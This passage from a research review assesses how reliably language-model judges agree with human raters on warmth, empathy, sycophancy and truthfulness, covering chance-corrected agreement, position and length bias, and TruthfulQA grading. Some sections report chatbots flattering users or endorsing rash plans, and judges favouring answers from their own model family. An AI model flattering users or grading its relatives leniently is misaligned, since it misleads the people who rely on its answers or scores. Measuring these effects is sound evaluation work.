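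A more likely explanation is that raw agreement and kappa cover different items. Raw agreement in the audit leaves out the comparisons that people called ties. Norman and colleagues don't say whether kappa also leaves them out, but a chance rate of one third makes sense only if ties were included. The original MT-Bench results fit this explanation. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, counting ties lowered GPT-4's agreement with people from 85% to 66%. With a chance rate of one third, 66% agreement gives a kappa of 0.49. If this explanation is right, chance correction alone would account for 7 to 15 points of the gap, and ties would account for most of the rest.

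RewardBench offers a check because its human labels include no ties. GPT-5.4 had 94% raw agreement with those labels and a kappa of 0.879. For two balanced labels, correcting 94% agreement for chance gives a kappa of 0.88.

The low MT-Bench kappas therefore seem to come largely from close calls, where a judge and a person disagree about whether either answer is better. People also disagree with each other about this. In Zheng and colleagues' data, two people agreed on 63% of first-turn votes and 67% of second-turn votes when ties were counted. By the same calculation, this gives a kappa of about 0.45 to 0.50, and about half of the 21 judges had kappas at least that high. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that the better judges predict a person's overall preference about as well as another person would.

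Kappa can be misleading as well. The standard loading script for RewardBench puts the better answer first in every pair, so the correct label never varies. A judge that chose the better answer 95% of the time would get a kappa of 0, because always answering "first" would do at least as well. Norman and colleagues predicted kappas of at most 0.05 for this reason. When they randomised the order, kappa ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

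### The best judge depends on the benchmark

Eleven of the 21 judges moved at least four places in the rankings between one benchmark and another. Norman and colleagues give the largest move as 14 places in their abstract and 15 in their results. Fifteen is correct, because Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth by kappa on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench.

Some of these changes in rank mean little. All 21 judges fall within 13.5 points of kappa on MT-Bench, with an average gap of less than a point between adjacent ranks, so a tiny difference can move a judge several places. Llama's fall is too large to dismiss this way. It was only slightly behind Claude Opus 4.6 on MT-Bench, which measures how well a judge predicts the answer people preferred. On JudgeBench, which measures how well a judge identifies the correct answer, Llama's kappa was 0.283 and Opus's was 0.875. A team that chose a truthfulness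 judge by its MT-Bench score would have had little reason to prefer Opus.

### Position bias in stable judges

Qwen 3 8B had the highest retest reliability in the audit and also the strongest position bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same pattern, but less strongly. Norman and colleagues call this a "consistency-bias paradox", although a fixed preference for one position would produce both high reliability and strong bias.

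A position bias near zero can also be misleading because it is an average, so shifts towards the first position cancel out shifts towards the second. MiniMax M2.7 had a position bias of only 0.020, yet it changed its verdict on 18% of pairs when the answers were swapped, almost as often as Qwen 3 8B. Some of those changes were probably noise, since MiniMax's verdicts were also among the least repeatable.

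Judges flipped more often on harder material. The median rate rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 13% to 38%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less on JudgeBench, at about 2%. Position is now a small problem for the strongest judges, and running each comparison in both orders shows how large it is for any other judge.

### Has length stopped mattering?

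In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested whether padding an answer could fool LLM judges. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list without adding information, and inserted the reworded copy above the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time.

In 2026, Norman and colleagues found that length had almost no effect on verdicts. For all 21 judges, the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length was below 0.011. Earlier reports had found that length and style explained 20–40% of the variance. Norman and colleagues concluded that verbosity bias no longer needs to be a leading concern under standard pairwise prompts.

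But these numbers measure different things. Among naturally occurring answers, a longer one may win because it contains more useful material, or lose because it rambles, and a correlation can't separate length from quality. A padding test keeps the useful content fixed. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, ran such a test by adding a fixed, innocuous string to answers. They measured a verbosity bias of 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 model and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. MiniMax M2.7, which was in both studies, had a correlation of 0.0004 in Norman and colleagues' audit. Padding probably affects newer judges less than it affected those of 2023, but a correlation near zero doesn't show that it has no effect.

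### Agreement varies widely between tasks

*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) is an earlier audit that covered far more qualities, with older models. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues tested 11 models on 20 datasets with more than 70,000 human-labelled items. Their collection, JUDGE-BENCH, is unrelated to JudgeBench. Where possible, they gave the models the same instructions as the human raters, which avoids the changes of definition that Chehbouni and colleagues found in other studies.

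GPT-4o, one of the strongest models in the test, had a kappa of 0.84 on judging which answer followed an instruction and 0.72 on judging whether a summary was faithful to its source, close to the 0.74 that individual people reached against the combined human label. On datasets about conversation safety, its kappa was about −0.2, so it agreed with the human labels less often than it would by chance. Every model's scores correlated only weakly with people's on how engaging a reply was, perhaps the quality in the collection closest to warmth.

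The safety results partly reflect how the experiment handled refusals. Models often declined to rate sensitive material or gave an explanation instead of a label, and Bavaresco and colleagues replaced each unusable reply with a random label. Random labels pull kappa towards zero, but they don't explain why it was negative. People also disagreed on the safety items, and individual raters' agreement with the combined label was only about 0.3.

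All the models agreed more with non-experts than with experts on graded ratings. Bavaresco and colleagues speculate that non-experts and the models may both rely more on surface features. The models also matched human ratings better on text written by people than on text written by machines, which is a concern because judges mostly grade machine text. But the two kinds of text came from different datasets, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. Asking the models to reason step by step or giving them examples did not reliably help.

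### Grading scales

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked 12 graduate students and six models to rate 150 items on three scales. The intraclass correlation between the average human score and the average model score was 0.853 on a scale of 0–5, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. The researchers recommend 0–5, but its lead over 0–100 is small, and agreement on the MT-Bench items was highest on 0–10.

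The task mattered much more than the scale. On the 0–5 scale, agreement was 0.91 for whether two sentences mean the same thing and 0.86 for toxicity. It was 0.58 for summary quality, 0.57 for questions from TruthfulQA (a set built around common misconceptions) and 0.52 for MT-Bench answers. Li and colleagues point out that the last three are hard to score from a single response without context or a reference answer. The pooled figure of 0.853 doesn't show these differences.

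Model and human scores can be close even when their correlation is low. On MT-Bench items, the average model score differed from the average human score by no more than 8.5% of the scale's range, the smallest error on any of the six benchmarks. These items probably received scores similar to one another, which lowers an intraclass correlation even for a good judge.

The models also agreed less with one another on these items than the students did. The reliability of their average score was 0.63 on MT-Bench, compared with 0.90 for the students. Part of this gap exists because there were 12 students and only six models, and averaging more raters removes more noise. With 12 equally noisy models, the reliability would be about 0.77, still below the students' figure.

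Vaugrante and Hagendorff's *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (October 2026) reported more favourable results with newer models. They tested every combination of ten models, four scales and three levels of prompt detail on about 500 sentences for sentiment and about 500 for toxicity. Ten to fifteen people had rated each sentence from 1 to 7. The average judge's mean score was 0.11 points from the human mean. For single sentences, the typical error was 0.37 points for sentiment and 0.61 for toxicity. The judges clearly outperformed two widely used toxicity classifiers.

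Changing the scale alone could move a judge's average toxicity score by up to 0.93 points, mainly because of a scale from −3 to 3. A judge may give a harmless sentence 0 on that scale because 0 suggests "neutral", but this converts to 4, the middle of the 1–7 scale. The −3 to 3 scale caused no such problem for sentiment, which has two opposite ends and a real neutral point.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff found smaller errors with fine scales such as 0–100, while Li and colleagues favoured 0–5. The results may be compatible, because Li and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale, whereas Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judges had to give whole numbers on the coarse ones. Rounding adds error when the target is an average of many people's ratings, such as 4.4.

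### Prompts and ambiguous items

Vaugrante and Hagendorff also tested judges on accuracy. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro answer 600 difficult questions from Humanity's Last Exam, then gave each judge the question, the answer and the correct solution. Across 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort, the judges were right 96.5% of the time, but on 47 ambiguous items they were right 64.4% of the time.

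Much of that drop comes from how Vaugrante and Hagendorff sorted the items. They called an item ambiguous if fewer than 90% of the 60 judges agreed on it, so more than 10% of the judges had to be wrong on each one, and average accuracy on these items had to be below 90%. They labeled the ambiguous items by hand but used the judges' majority answer as the label for the other 553. An error that nearly all the judges shared would therefore count as correct, so the 96.5% may be too high. The result on the ambiguous items is more informative about hard cases. The judges did only moderately better than chance on them, even though they had the reference solution.

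Longer prompts changed the kind of error more than the number. With the shortest prompt, the judges made 406 errors in 12,000 verdicts, and in about 330 of those they accepted a wrong answer. With the longest, they made 475 errors, and in about 250 of those they accepted a wrong answer. The longest prompt told the judges to reject an answer if its reasoning contained a critical error, even when the final result looked plausible, so they may have become stricter partly because they were judging the reasoning as well as the result. Lowering the models' reasoning effort made almost no difference.

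### Changing the judge model

The choice of model had the largest overall effect of the choices that Vaugrante and Hagendorff varied. Two judges that differed only in their model disagreed on 36.5% of the ambiguous items. On the 124 items where nearly all the judges agreed, GPT-5.5 was right 99.3% of the time and Gemini 3.7 Flash 96.4%, but their errors went in opposite directions. GPT-5.5 erred only by rejecting correct answers, and Gemini only by accepting wrong ones. Replacing GPT-5.5 with Gemini as the judge would therefore raise a chatbot's measured accuracy even if its answers stayed the same.

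Such replacements are hard to avoid because providers retire models and, Norman and colleagues warn, sometimes change hosted ones without notice. A newer or larger model is not always a better judge. Yang and colleagues compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive MiniMax releases. Of 18 comparisons between neighbouring versions, only two showed a statistically reliable gain, both from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up. On one dataset, the largest Qwen3 model scored 76.9% and the smallest 77.9%. A team that has to switch judges can grade the same texts with both to see how much of a change in scores comes from the judge.

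Combining judges helps if their errors differ. Yang and colleagues polled the smallest Qwen3 model five times per item and took the majority verdict. This raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2% because the model tended to repeat its mistakes. Vaugrante and Hagendorff averaged ratings from three different models, which reduced the average bias by 35% for toxicity and 37% for sentiment.

### Self-preference

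A judge may also favour text that it or a related model wrote. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own answers a win rate 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the judges also favoured some other models, so Zheng and colleagues drew no firm conclusion.

The difficulty is that a judge from a strong model family should often prefer its own family's answers, because they are better. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found a way to separate the two. They had judges from four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compare answers from all four, so that every judge saw every pairing in both orders. No judge graded its own text, only that of a relative. The average support that judge family j gives to candidate family c is then

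P(j, c) = 0.5 + b(c) + γ(j, c)

where b(c) is the candidate's general strength and γ(j, c) is any extra support from that particular judge. The obvious test compares a judge's support for its own family f with its support for the other three. Because both b and γ sum to zero across the four candidates, the result is 4/3 × (b(f) + γ(f, f)), which mixes favouritism with quality. Awuni and colleagues instead kept the candidate fixed and compared judges. The strength term cancels, leaving 4/3 × γ(f, f).

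In the uncorrected test, Qwen judges favoured their own family by 16 points and Yi judges showed no favouritism, but after the correction both favoured their own by 7.6 points. For example, Yi judges gave Yi's answers 49.7% support, while the other judges gave them 42.1%. The effect was 8.4 points for Gemma, 3.4 for Llama and 6.7 overall. It did not shrink when the researchers accounted for human verdicts on a subset of the answers, although their two human raters agreed on only two-thirds of the items.

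Familiarity may explain much of the same-family effect. Text from a judge's own family was more predictable to the judge, which assigned each token about twice the probability on average. When Awuni and colleagues added predictability to their statistical model, the effect fell by 61%. They describe this as an association, not proof of the cause.

These judges were weak by the standards of late 2026. They reversed their verdict on 55% of pairs when the order changed, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses, so position strongly influenced them. Awuni and colleagues counted those reversals as ties, which removes position bias but can also hide favouritism. The size of the effect could be quite different in current frontier judges.

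Judges' preference for their own model family also varies between tasks. In a similar comparison, *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that Gemma and Llama favoured their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points, while Qwen rated its own 2.8 points lower than the other judges did. Even a small preference can matter when systems have similar scores. Awuni and colleagues found a median gap of 1.09 points between adjacent models in a snapshot of the top ten on AlpacaEval 2.0, a public leaderboard.

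## How judges compare with people on warmth and empathy

Few of the human labels in the large audits concern warmth or similar qualities. In a smaller group of studies, people and language models rated the same texts for empathy, emotional support, encouragement or flattery. Agreement ranges from near-expert to almost none, depending heavily on what the raters were asked and on whether researchers compare ratings of single replies or averages.

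### Empathy in 200 conversations

The most favourable evidence for language models as judges of empathy comes from *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025). The study used 200 text conversations, 50 from each of four datasets, in which someone describes a personal difficulty and a human supporter responds. The datasets contain short chats between paid online workers, replies to Reddit posts, written responses to voice recordings, and live four-minute chats about a problem at work. Each dataset has its own questionnaire, and the four questionnaires contain 21 questions in total, such as how much a reply would make the person feel cared for, or how much unsolicited advice the supporter gave.

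Three communication specialists, who all co-wrote the paper, answered the questions independently and gave 1,050 ratings each. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered the same questions. A third set of ratings came from crowdworkers, who are paid to do small tasks online. Most of the crowdworkers' ratings were included in the original datasets.

To measure agreement, Kumar and colleagues used a weighted form of kappa, which treats a near miss as less serious than a wide one:

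κ_w = 1 − Σ (i − j)² oᵢⱼ / Σ (i − j)² eᵢⱼ

Here i and j are two raters' scores for the same item, oᵢⱼ is the share of items with that pair of scores, and eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance. Scores of 4 and 5 add 1 to the penalty, and scores of 1 and 5 add 16.

Across the 21 questions, the median weighted kappa was 0.58 for pairs of experts and 0.60 for the experts and Gemini, the model that Kumar and colleagues used in their main analysis. For the experts and the crowd it was 0.33. (The paper's discussion gives this last figure as 0.20, but the 21 values in its results have a median of 0.33.) The medians cover large differences between questions:

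| What the question asks about | Experts with one another | Experts with Gemini | Experts with the crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Giving practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Expressing warmth, compassion or concern | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Making the person feel cared for | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Communicating an understanding of the person's experience | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
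| Empathy, as a single score | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Fluency | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Dismissing the person's emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

Only one of the 21 questions mentions warmth by name, and both Gemini and the crowd did well on it. For that dataset, the crowd was a single worker per reply with up to an hour of training. With 50 conversations, the difference between 0.64 and 0.70 is too small to rank the two, but a briefly trained person was at least as good a substitute for the experts as the model was.

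Gemini did worst at noticing when a supporter dismissed someone's feelings. The other two models had the same weakness, and asking the models to reason step by step did not help. A judge would need this ability to catch cold or belittling replies.

### Experts as a benchmark

Many studies treat the experts' majority or median rating as the correct answer and score the judge on how often it matches. By that standard, Gemini failed on both fluency and dismissing emotions. But the experts barely agreed with one another on fluency, perhaps because most of the replies were about equally fluent, so Gemini's low score is weak evidence that it judges fluency badly. The experts agreed moderately well on dismissing emotions, so Gemini missed something there that people could see.

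Disagreement between experts can also be a sign that a question has two readings. Three experts judged whether a reply communicated an understanding of the person's experience. Two of them had an agreement score of 0.62 with each other, but only 0.26 and 0.29 with the third. Kumar and colleagues attribute the low agreement on this question to its unclear wording. Scoring a judge against a single correct answer would have hidden this problem.

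The usual accuracy statistics also depend on how the rating scale is divided. One of them, F1, combines how many of a judge's labels are right with how many of the true cases the judge finds. The experts' average F1 was 63.9 on a three-point questionnaire and 32.0 on a seven-point one, largely because exact matches are harder on a longer scale. Some researchers avoid this by splitting the scale into "high" and "low", but the result then depends on where they split it. In one comparison with the crowd, on whether a reply would make the person feel accepted, F1 ranged from 45 to 94.7 depending on the split.

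The quality of an expert benchmark depends on how well the experts were prepared. Kumar and colleagues gave their experts a brief overview and no joint training, and they describe the resulting agreement as a lower bound. Trained coders using a different scheme for supportive messages have reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.73. A judge that matches lightly prepared experts might fall short of well-prepared ones.

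### Was the model level with the experts?

The figures of 0.58 and 0.60 come from different kinds of comparison. The first compares one expert with another, while the second compares Gemini with the median of all three, which is less noisy than any one expert's rating. If three experts agree pairwise at 0.58, a fourth who was just as good should agree with their average at about

0.58 × √3 / √(1 + 2 × 0.58) ≈ 0.68

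This estimate is only approximate because it treats kappa as a correlation and the median as an average. By the same formula, Gemini's 0.60 corresponds to about 0.51 with a single expert. Gemini was therefore close to the experts but probably somewhat below them.

The paper's supplementary results, which compare all three models with the experts, support the same conclusion. The medians over the 21 questions are 0.53 for Gemini, 0.52 for Claude and 0.40 for GPT-4o. Gemini's figure may be lower there because the comparison uses individual experts instead of their median. GPT-4o's result shows that the choice of model mattered, although all three models are now old and newer ones may do better.

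The models also had more help than the crowd. Their prompt included a long guide to empathic communication and three example conversations with expert scores. The guide advised supporters to acknowledge feelings before solving problems and to ask permission before giving advice. This help may explain why Gemini agreed with the experts far more than with the crowd, whereas Bavaresco and colleagues found that models generally agreed more with non-experts. Kumar and colleagues showed that a model can learn to apply a specialist's standard from a prompt, but not that it would reach the same ratings if simply asked how empathic a reply was.

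That standard also differs from warmth. The crowd gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions, and Kumar and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers gave supporters credit for meaning well. Giving that credit is a mistake when rating skill at supportive conversation. But if warmth means perceived good intent, the crowd's ratings may have been closer to a measure of warmth than the experts' were.

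Every supporter in the study was human, and Bavaresco and colleagues found that model judges agreed less closely with human raters on machine-written text. A chatbot that uses the recommended phrases in every reply could be harder to judge than a person who uses them occasionally.

### Overlapping ratings and the halo effect

The experts often gave similar scores to qualities that the questionnaires treat as separate. Kumar and colleagues measured this with the variance inflation factor:

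VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

A variance inflation factor (VIF) of 10 means that the other ratings on a questionnaire predict 90% of the variation in one rating (an R² of 0.9). The VIF exceeded 10 for eight of the nine questions on one questionnaire, which asks separately whether a reply would make someone feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen. Few people could distinguish all of these, so agreeing with experts on every question shows little more about a judge than agreeing on one.

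The VIF was also above 10 for all three questions on another questionnaire, which asks about empathy, relevance and fluency. These qualities are different, since a clumsy sentence can still be kind. A *halo effect*, in which a rater's impression of one quality affects the scores they give to others, would produce this overlap. The overlap would also appear if the more empathic supporters really did write better, and the ratings alone can't separate the two explanations.

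Critics often say that LLM judges confuse one criterion with another, but human raters may do this too. If people rate a text as warmer because it seems fluent or competent (a halo effect), a judge with the same bias will agree with them more than a judge that rates each quality separately. Agreement with human ratings is therefore not enough to show that a chatbot became warmer, and not just more fluent or competent. Evaluators also need texts that differ in warmth but not in other qualities.

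### Concrete behaviours are easier to judge

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* reports a similar test of newer judges, using 300 chatbot replies from 25 models. A group of 151 people rated the replies, and nearly every reply had at least two human raters. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the same replies, but none rated replies from its own developer's models. For single replies, the correlation between human and judge ratings ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness.

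The table shows all five qualities. The first three columns of figures are intraclass correlations, and the last contains ordinary correlations between averages for each of the 25 models.

| Quality | People with one another | Judges with one another | People with judges, single replies | People with judges, averages per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardedness (caution, refusal) | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
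| Verbosity (disclaimers, preambles, extra offers) | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Responsiveness (adapting to and engaging with the user) | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Boldness (originality, strong opinions) | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| Deference (keeping to the request, withholding judgement) | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.38 |

Judges did best on qualities that a rater can identify by pointing to something specific in the reply, such as a refusal or a disclaimer. Whether a reply is deferential, by contrast, depends on how much judgement the rater thinks a chatbot should offer. The paper presents this pattern only as a description of its results, and five qualities are too few to establish a rule. Responsiveness is a partial exception, because people agreed with one another least on it but the judges still matched them fairly well.

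Kumar and colleagues found a similar pattern with different texts and questions. Their experts agreed well on whether a supporter asked questions or gave advice, but less well on whether a reply showed understanding, which requires guessing what the supporter meant and how the other person took it. Gemini tended to agree more with the experts on questions where the experts agreed more with one another, with a correlation of 0.67 between the two sets of kappas across the 21 questions.

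Responsiveness is the closest of the five qualities to warmth, because it includes enthusiasm and rapport. Its figure of 0.42 for single replies suggests that judges detect some of what people perceive but miss much of it. An evaluator could try to improve on this by replacing "How warm is this reply?" with more concrete questions, such as whether the reply acknowledges the user's feelings or offers help. That would probably make the ratings more consistent, but a reply can meet all of these criteria and still seem insincere to its reader.

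### Why averages agree better than single replies

For all five qualities, people and judges agreed more about a model's average score than about a single reply. On boldness, agreement rose from 0.16 for single replies to 0.57 for averages. This is because much of the disagreement about a single reply is random, as when one person finds a joke bold and another finds it silly, and these differences tend to cancel out over many replies.

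A simplified example shows how much averaging over replies can raise the correlation between human and judge ratings. Suppose the models' true levels of some quality have a variance of 1, and the noise in each human or judge rating of a single reply has a variance of 5. If the two sources of noise are independent, the correlation between human and judge ratings of single replies is 1 / (1 + 5), or 0.17. If each model's score is instead the average of 12 replies, the noise variance falls to 5/12 and the correlation rises to 1 / (1 + 5/12), or 0.71, even though the judge is no more accurate on any single reply.

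A judge that is poor at picking out individual cold replies may still be useful for finding which of two chatbots is colder on average. But averaging over more replies would not remove a consistent bias towards one chatbot's style.

The averages in the table are probably somewhat too favourable, because the researcher chose the 300 replies to cover low, middle and high judge scores, and a wider range of scores tends to raise correlations. The correlations with the human averages ranged from 0.25 for deference to 0.63 for guardedness when the researcher used the judges' scores for all 2,500 replies collected from the models. These figures are also imprecise because there were only 25 models. The 95% confidence interval for responsiveness was 0.06 to 0.86.

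The human averages were noisy too. The models had a median of 37 human ratings each, but when the researcher split these ratings into random halves and compared them, the estimated reliability of the averages was only 0.31 to 0.62. Some of the remaining disagreement between people and judges therefore comes from noise in the human ratings.

### Companion chatbots

In *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?*, Zhou, Guan and Zhang (2026) tested chatbots as friends and romantic partners. They had language models play both sides of each conversation and instructed some of them to behave like people with a particular attachment style, such as avoiding closeness, or craving it and fearing rejection. Two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5, scored the conversations. Four student volunteers scored a random sample of 192 conversations covering six versions of the chatbots.

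Zhou and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.545 between the volunteers and each judge. With only six chatbots to rank, small changes to the analysis can shift that number substantially. They correlated the volunteers' average ranks with the judge's ranks. A rank correlation normally requires converting the average ranks into a ranking first, which gives about 0.35. Ranking the chatbots by the volunteers' average scores gives 0.60 with Claude and 0.49 with GPT-5. Much of the agreement also comes from one version of DeepSeek that the researchers had told to avoid closeness, which both judges and three of the four volunteers put last. Without it, the correlation is at most 0.30.

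The two judges agreed with each other almost perfectly. Their Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between rankings that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.971, compared with 0.579 for the four volunteers. Both judges gave the top rank to a version of DeepSeek instructed to crave closeness, but the volunteers placed it in the middle.

The judges and the volunteers differed in how they scored emotional support, which covers reassurance and empathy. The judges gave the closeness-seeking version 4.77 out of 5 and the distant version 2.33, while the volunteers gave them 3.59 and 3.48. The judges may have reacted more strongly than people did to affectionate or cold wording. Part of the difference could also come from averaging four volunteers who used the scale in different ways, and each score covers only 11 or 12 conversations. Still, a developer who read only the judges' scores would think the instructions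 had made a large difference to emotional support, even though the volunteers rated the two versions almost the same.

### Encouragement and flattery

A judge can also rank texts much as people do but score them too high or too low overall. In *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement*, Shin, Han and colleagues (2026) studied how chatbots respond when a user plans something rash, such as leaving a secure job to write full-time with about 500 followers. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored each conversation from 0 to 100 for how strongly the chatbot endorsed the plan. Encouragement, optimism, praise and a supportive tone raised the score, while warnings and advice to be cautious lowered it. The score includes some elements of warmth but doesn't measure warmth itself, since a warm friend might advise against the plan.

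Two of the authors scored 72 of the 324 conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced them or whether the user had sounded distressed. The rank correlation was 0.83 between the two authors' scores and 0.70 between their average scores and Gemini's. But both authors gave scores about 24 points higher than Gemini did.

An offset of that size can change how a result is interpreted. When users expressed distress, Gemini's average endorsement score was 31.5, which suggests more caution than encouragement. Adding 24 points raises it to about 55, which suggests slightly more encouragement than caution. Such an offset doesn't affect rank correlations or the version of the intraclass correlation that Shin and colleagues report, which was 0.80.

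The offset matters less for Shin and colleagues' main finding, that distress raised endorsement by 12.9 points compared with a conversation of the same length and content without the emotion, because a constant error cancels when one average is subtracted from another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rescored all the conversations and gave averages about 10 points higher than Gemini's, but its scores showed nearly the same effect, 13.9 points. However, the human scores can't confirm that the error was constant, because Shin and colleagues chose the 72 conversations for balanced coverage and did not use them to re-estimate the effect of emotion.

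Flattery seems easier for judges to rate. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had about 1,500 people make choices such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. In two conditions, people first discussed the choice with a chatbot. Claude Sonnet 4 then rated about 10,000 conversations for how flattering and how agreeable the chatbot had been, on scales from 1 to 9. Research assistants rated a random subset, and their ratings correlated strongly with Claude's.

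The correlation also held within each version of the chatbot. The researchers had told one version to help people feel confident in the way they were leaning, so if the correlation had appeared only across the two versions, Claude might just have been telling an ordinary chatbot from an exaggeratedly supportive one.

Conlon and Schwardmann also measured sycophancy more concretely. They listed 201 arguments that could come up across their 30 tasks, had Claude mark which ones the chatbot raised, and counted how many of those supported the user's initial leaning. For the ordinary chatbot, 62% did. A judge has much less room for interpretation when deciding whether a particular argument appears in a conversation than when deciding whether the conversation is sycophantic.

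### Standing in for an onlooker

In all these comparisons, the people who checked the judges read the exchanges but did not take part in them. A judge can reasonably replace such readers on questions where the readers agree with one another and the judge has matched them on similar texts. The case for doing so is stronger for average scores than for scores of single replies, and for differences between chatbots than for absolute levels.

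A judge's agreement with outside observers also depends on who they are. In Kumar and colleagues' study, Gemini's median weighted kappa with crowdworkers was 0.30, half its figure with the experts. On whether a reply would make someone feel cared for, its kappa with crowdworkers was 0.10. Some of the gap is noise, since only a few crowdworkers rated each reply. Still, a team that wanted to know how ordinary readers would see its chatbot could not rely on Gemini's agreement with communication professors.

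A model that matched onlookers' ratings perfectly would still not show how the recipient felt. In one of the four datasets, the people who had described their troubles also rated the replies they received. Their ratings had a median kappa of only 0.11 with the experts' and 0.33 with the crowd's. Kumar and colleagues caution that the recipients and the crowd both favoured the top of the scale, which could account for some of their closer agreement.

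In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, people responded to a chatbot quite differently from what the text of their conversations suggested. Claude and the research assistants largely agreed about which conversations were flattering, and the more supportive version of the chatbot was clearly more flattering than the ordinary one. But the people who talked to the supportive version found it less useful and less enjoyable.

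## How judges compare with people on truthfulness

Raters have to decide what a sentence asserts before they can compare it with the facts, and they don't always agree on what it asserts. This complicates the grading of truthfulness, which ought otherwise to be easier to grade than warmth because the facts don't depend on who is reading.

### What counts as a truthful answer

TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is a set of 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, with explicit grading rules. An answer is truthful if it asserts nothing false. A claim counts as true only if it describes the literal truth about the real world, so "Libras have friendly personalities" is false even though an astrologer would accept it.

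Lin and colleagues asked GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the time, "What happens if you crack your knuckles a lot?" It answered that "you may develop arthritis". A lenient rater could pass this answer because the claim is only that you "may" develop arthritis, and some people who crack their knuckles do, as do some who don't. A strict rater would fail it because, as a reply to a question about the habit's effects, it implies that cracking your knuckles can cause arthritis, which is a misconception. Lin and colleagues labelled it false. They describe their standard as literal, but the literal reading here is the lenient one, and their label depends on what the sentence conveys as a reply.

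Suppose the answer had been "Some people believe that it causes arthritis." That is true, so it seems to count as truthful under Lin and colleagues' definition, but a reader could come away with the same misconception. They also count "No comment", "I don't know" and true but irrelevant statements as truthful. A rater who thinks a truthful answer should leave its reader better informed would mark all of these as untruthful.

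People sometimes disagree about which answer is true, even when they have reference answers to choose from. Lin and colleagues showed an outside researcher 100 of the questions, each with one true and one false answer, and the researcher disagreed with them on 7%. The team suspects that the researcher got some of these wrong by rushing.

Disagreement can be much wider when raters grade an explanation as well as a conclusion. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam answer that one examiner scored 1 and another 7. The candidate reached an acceptable conclusion without naming the decisive legal provision. The stricter examiner gave minimal credit because of this omission, while the other took the provision to be implicit. Three LLM judges gave the answer between 5.5 and 6. The accuracy of those scores depends on which examiner applied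 the right standard.

### The first trained truthfulness judge

Human grading was expensive, so Lin and colleagues also trained a judge called GPT-judge. They fine-tuned a version of GPT-3, training it further on examples of a single task. Each example consisted of a question, an answer and a true-or-false label. The answers included about 6,900 reference answers that the researchers wrote and about 15,500 model answers that people labelled.

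GPT-judge matched human labels on 90–96% of answers from models that Lin and colleagues had left out of its training. But every example came from the same 817 questions, so this result shows only that GPT-judge could handle new answers to familiar questions. It also matched the labels on 89.5% of answers written by a human participant, but 94% of that person's answers were true, so a judge that labelled everything "true" would have done better. The best model was truthful on only 58% of questions, so a judge would have to tell true answers from false ones to exceed 90% accuracy on that model's answers.

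OpenAI retired its original GPT-3 models in early 2024, which made GPT-judge unavailable. Researchers replaced it with a judge built on Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta that anyone can download and run. Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues (2025) report in *Truth Knows No Language* that the replacement gave similar results.

### Truthfulness in five languages

Calvo Figueras and colleagues had TruthfulQA professionally translated from English into Basque, Catalan, Galician and Spanish. In each language, people labelled four models' answers to 100 questions, and the researchers compared six trained judges' verdicts with those labels. The judge that agreed most closely with people was Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model that the researchers had trained on GPT-judge's data and machine translations of it. Its kappa was between 0.70 and 0.75 in every language except Basque, where it was 0.60.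 The Llama 2 judge, trained only on English, did almost as well in English (0.71) but reached only 0.20 in Basque.

The Gemma judge agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another. This is good evidence that a small trained judge can replace a person on this test, but Calvo Figueras and colleagues compared annotators on only 50 answers per language. They also chose the best judge using the same labels they used to measure its agreement.

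The judges seemed to do much worse on informativeness, but this may be partly because three of the four models gave few uninformative answers. For these three, which were trained to follow instructions, the judges' agreement with people was very low, and many judges labelled no answers uninformative. People had labelled 83–98% of these models' answers informative, and kappa is often low when one label is rare. On the fourth model, which had no such training and evaded more questions, a Gemma judge reached a kappa of 0.78.

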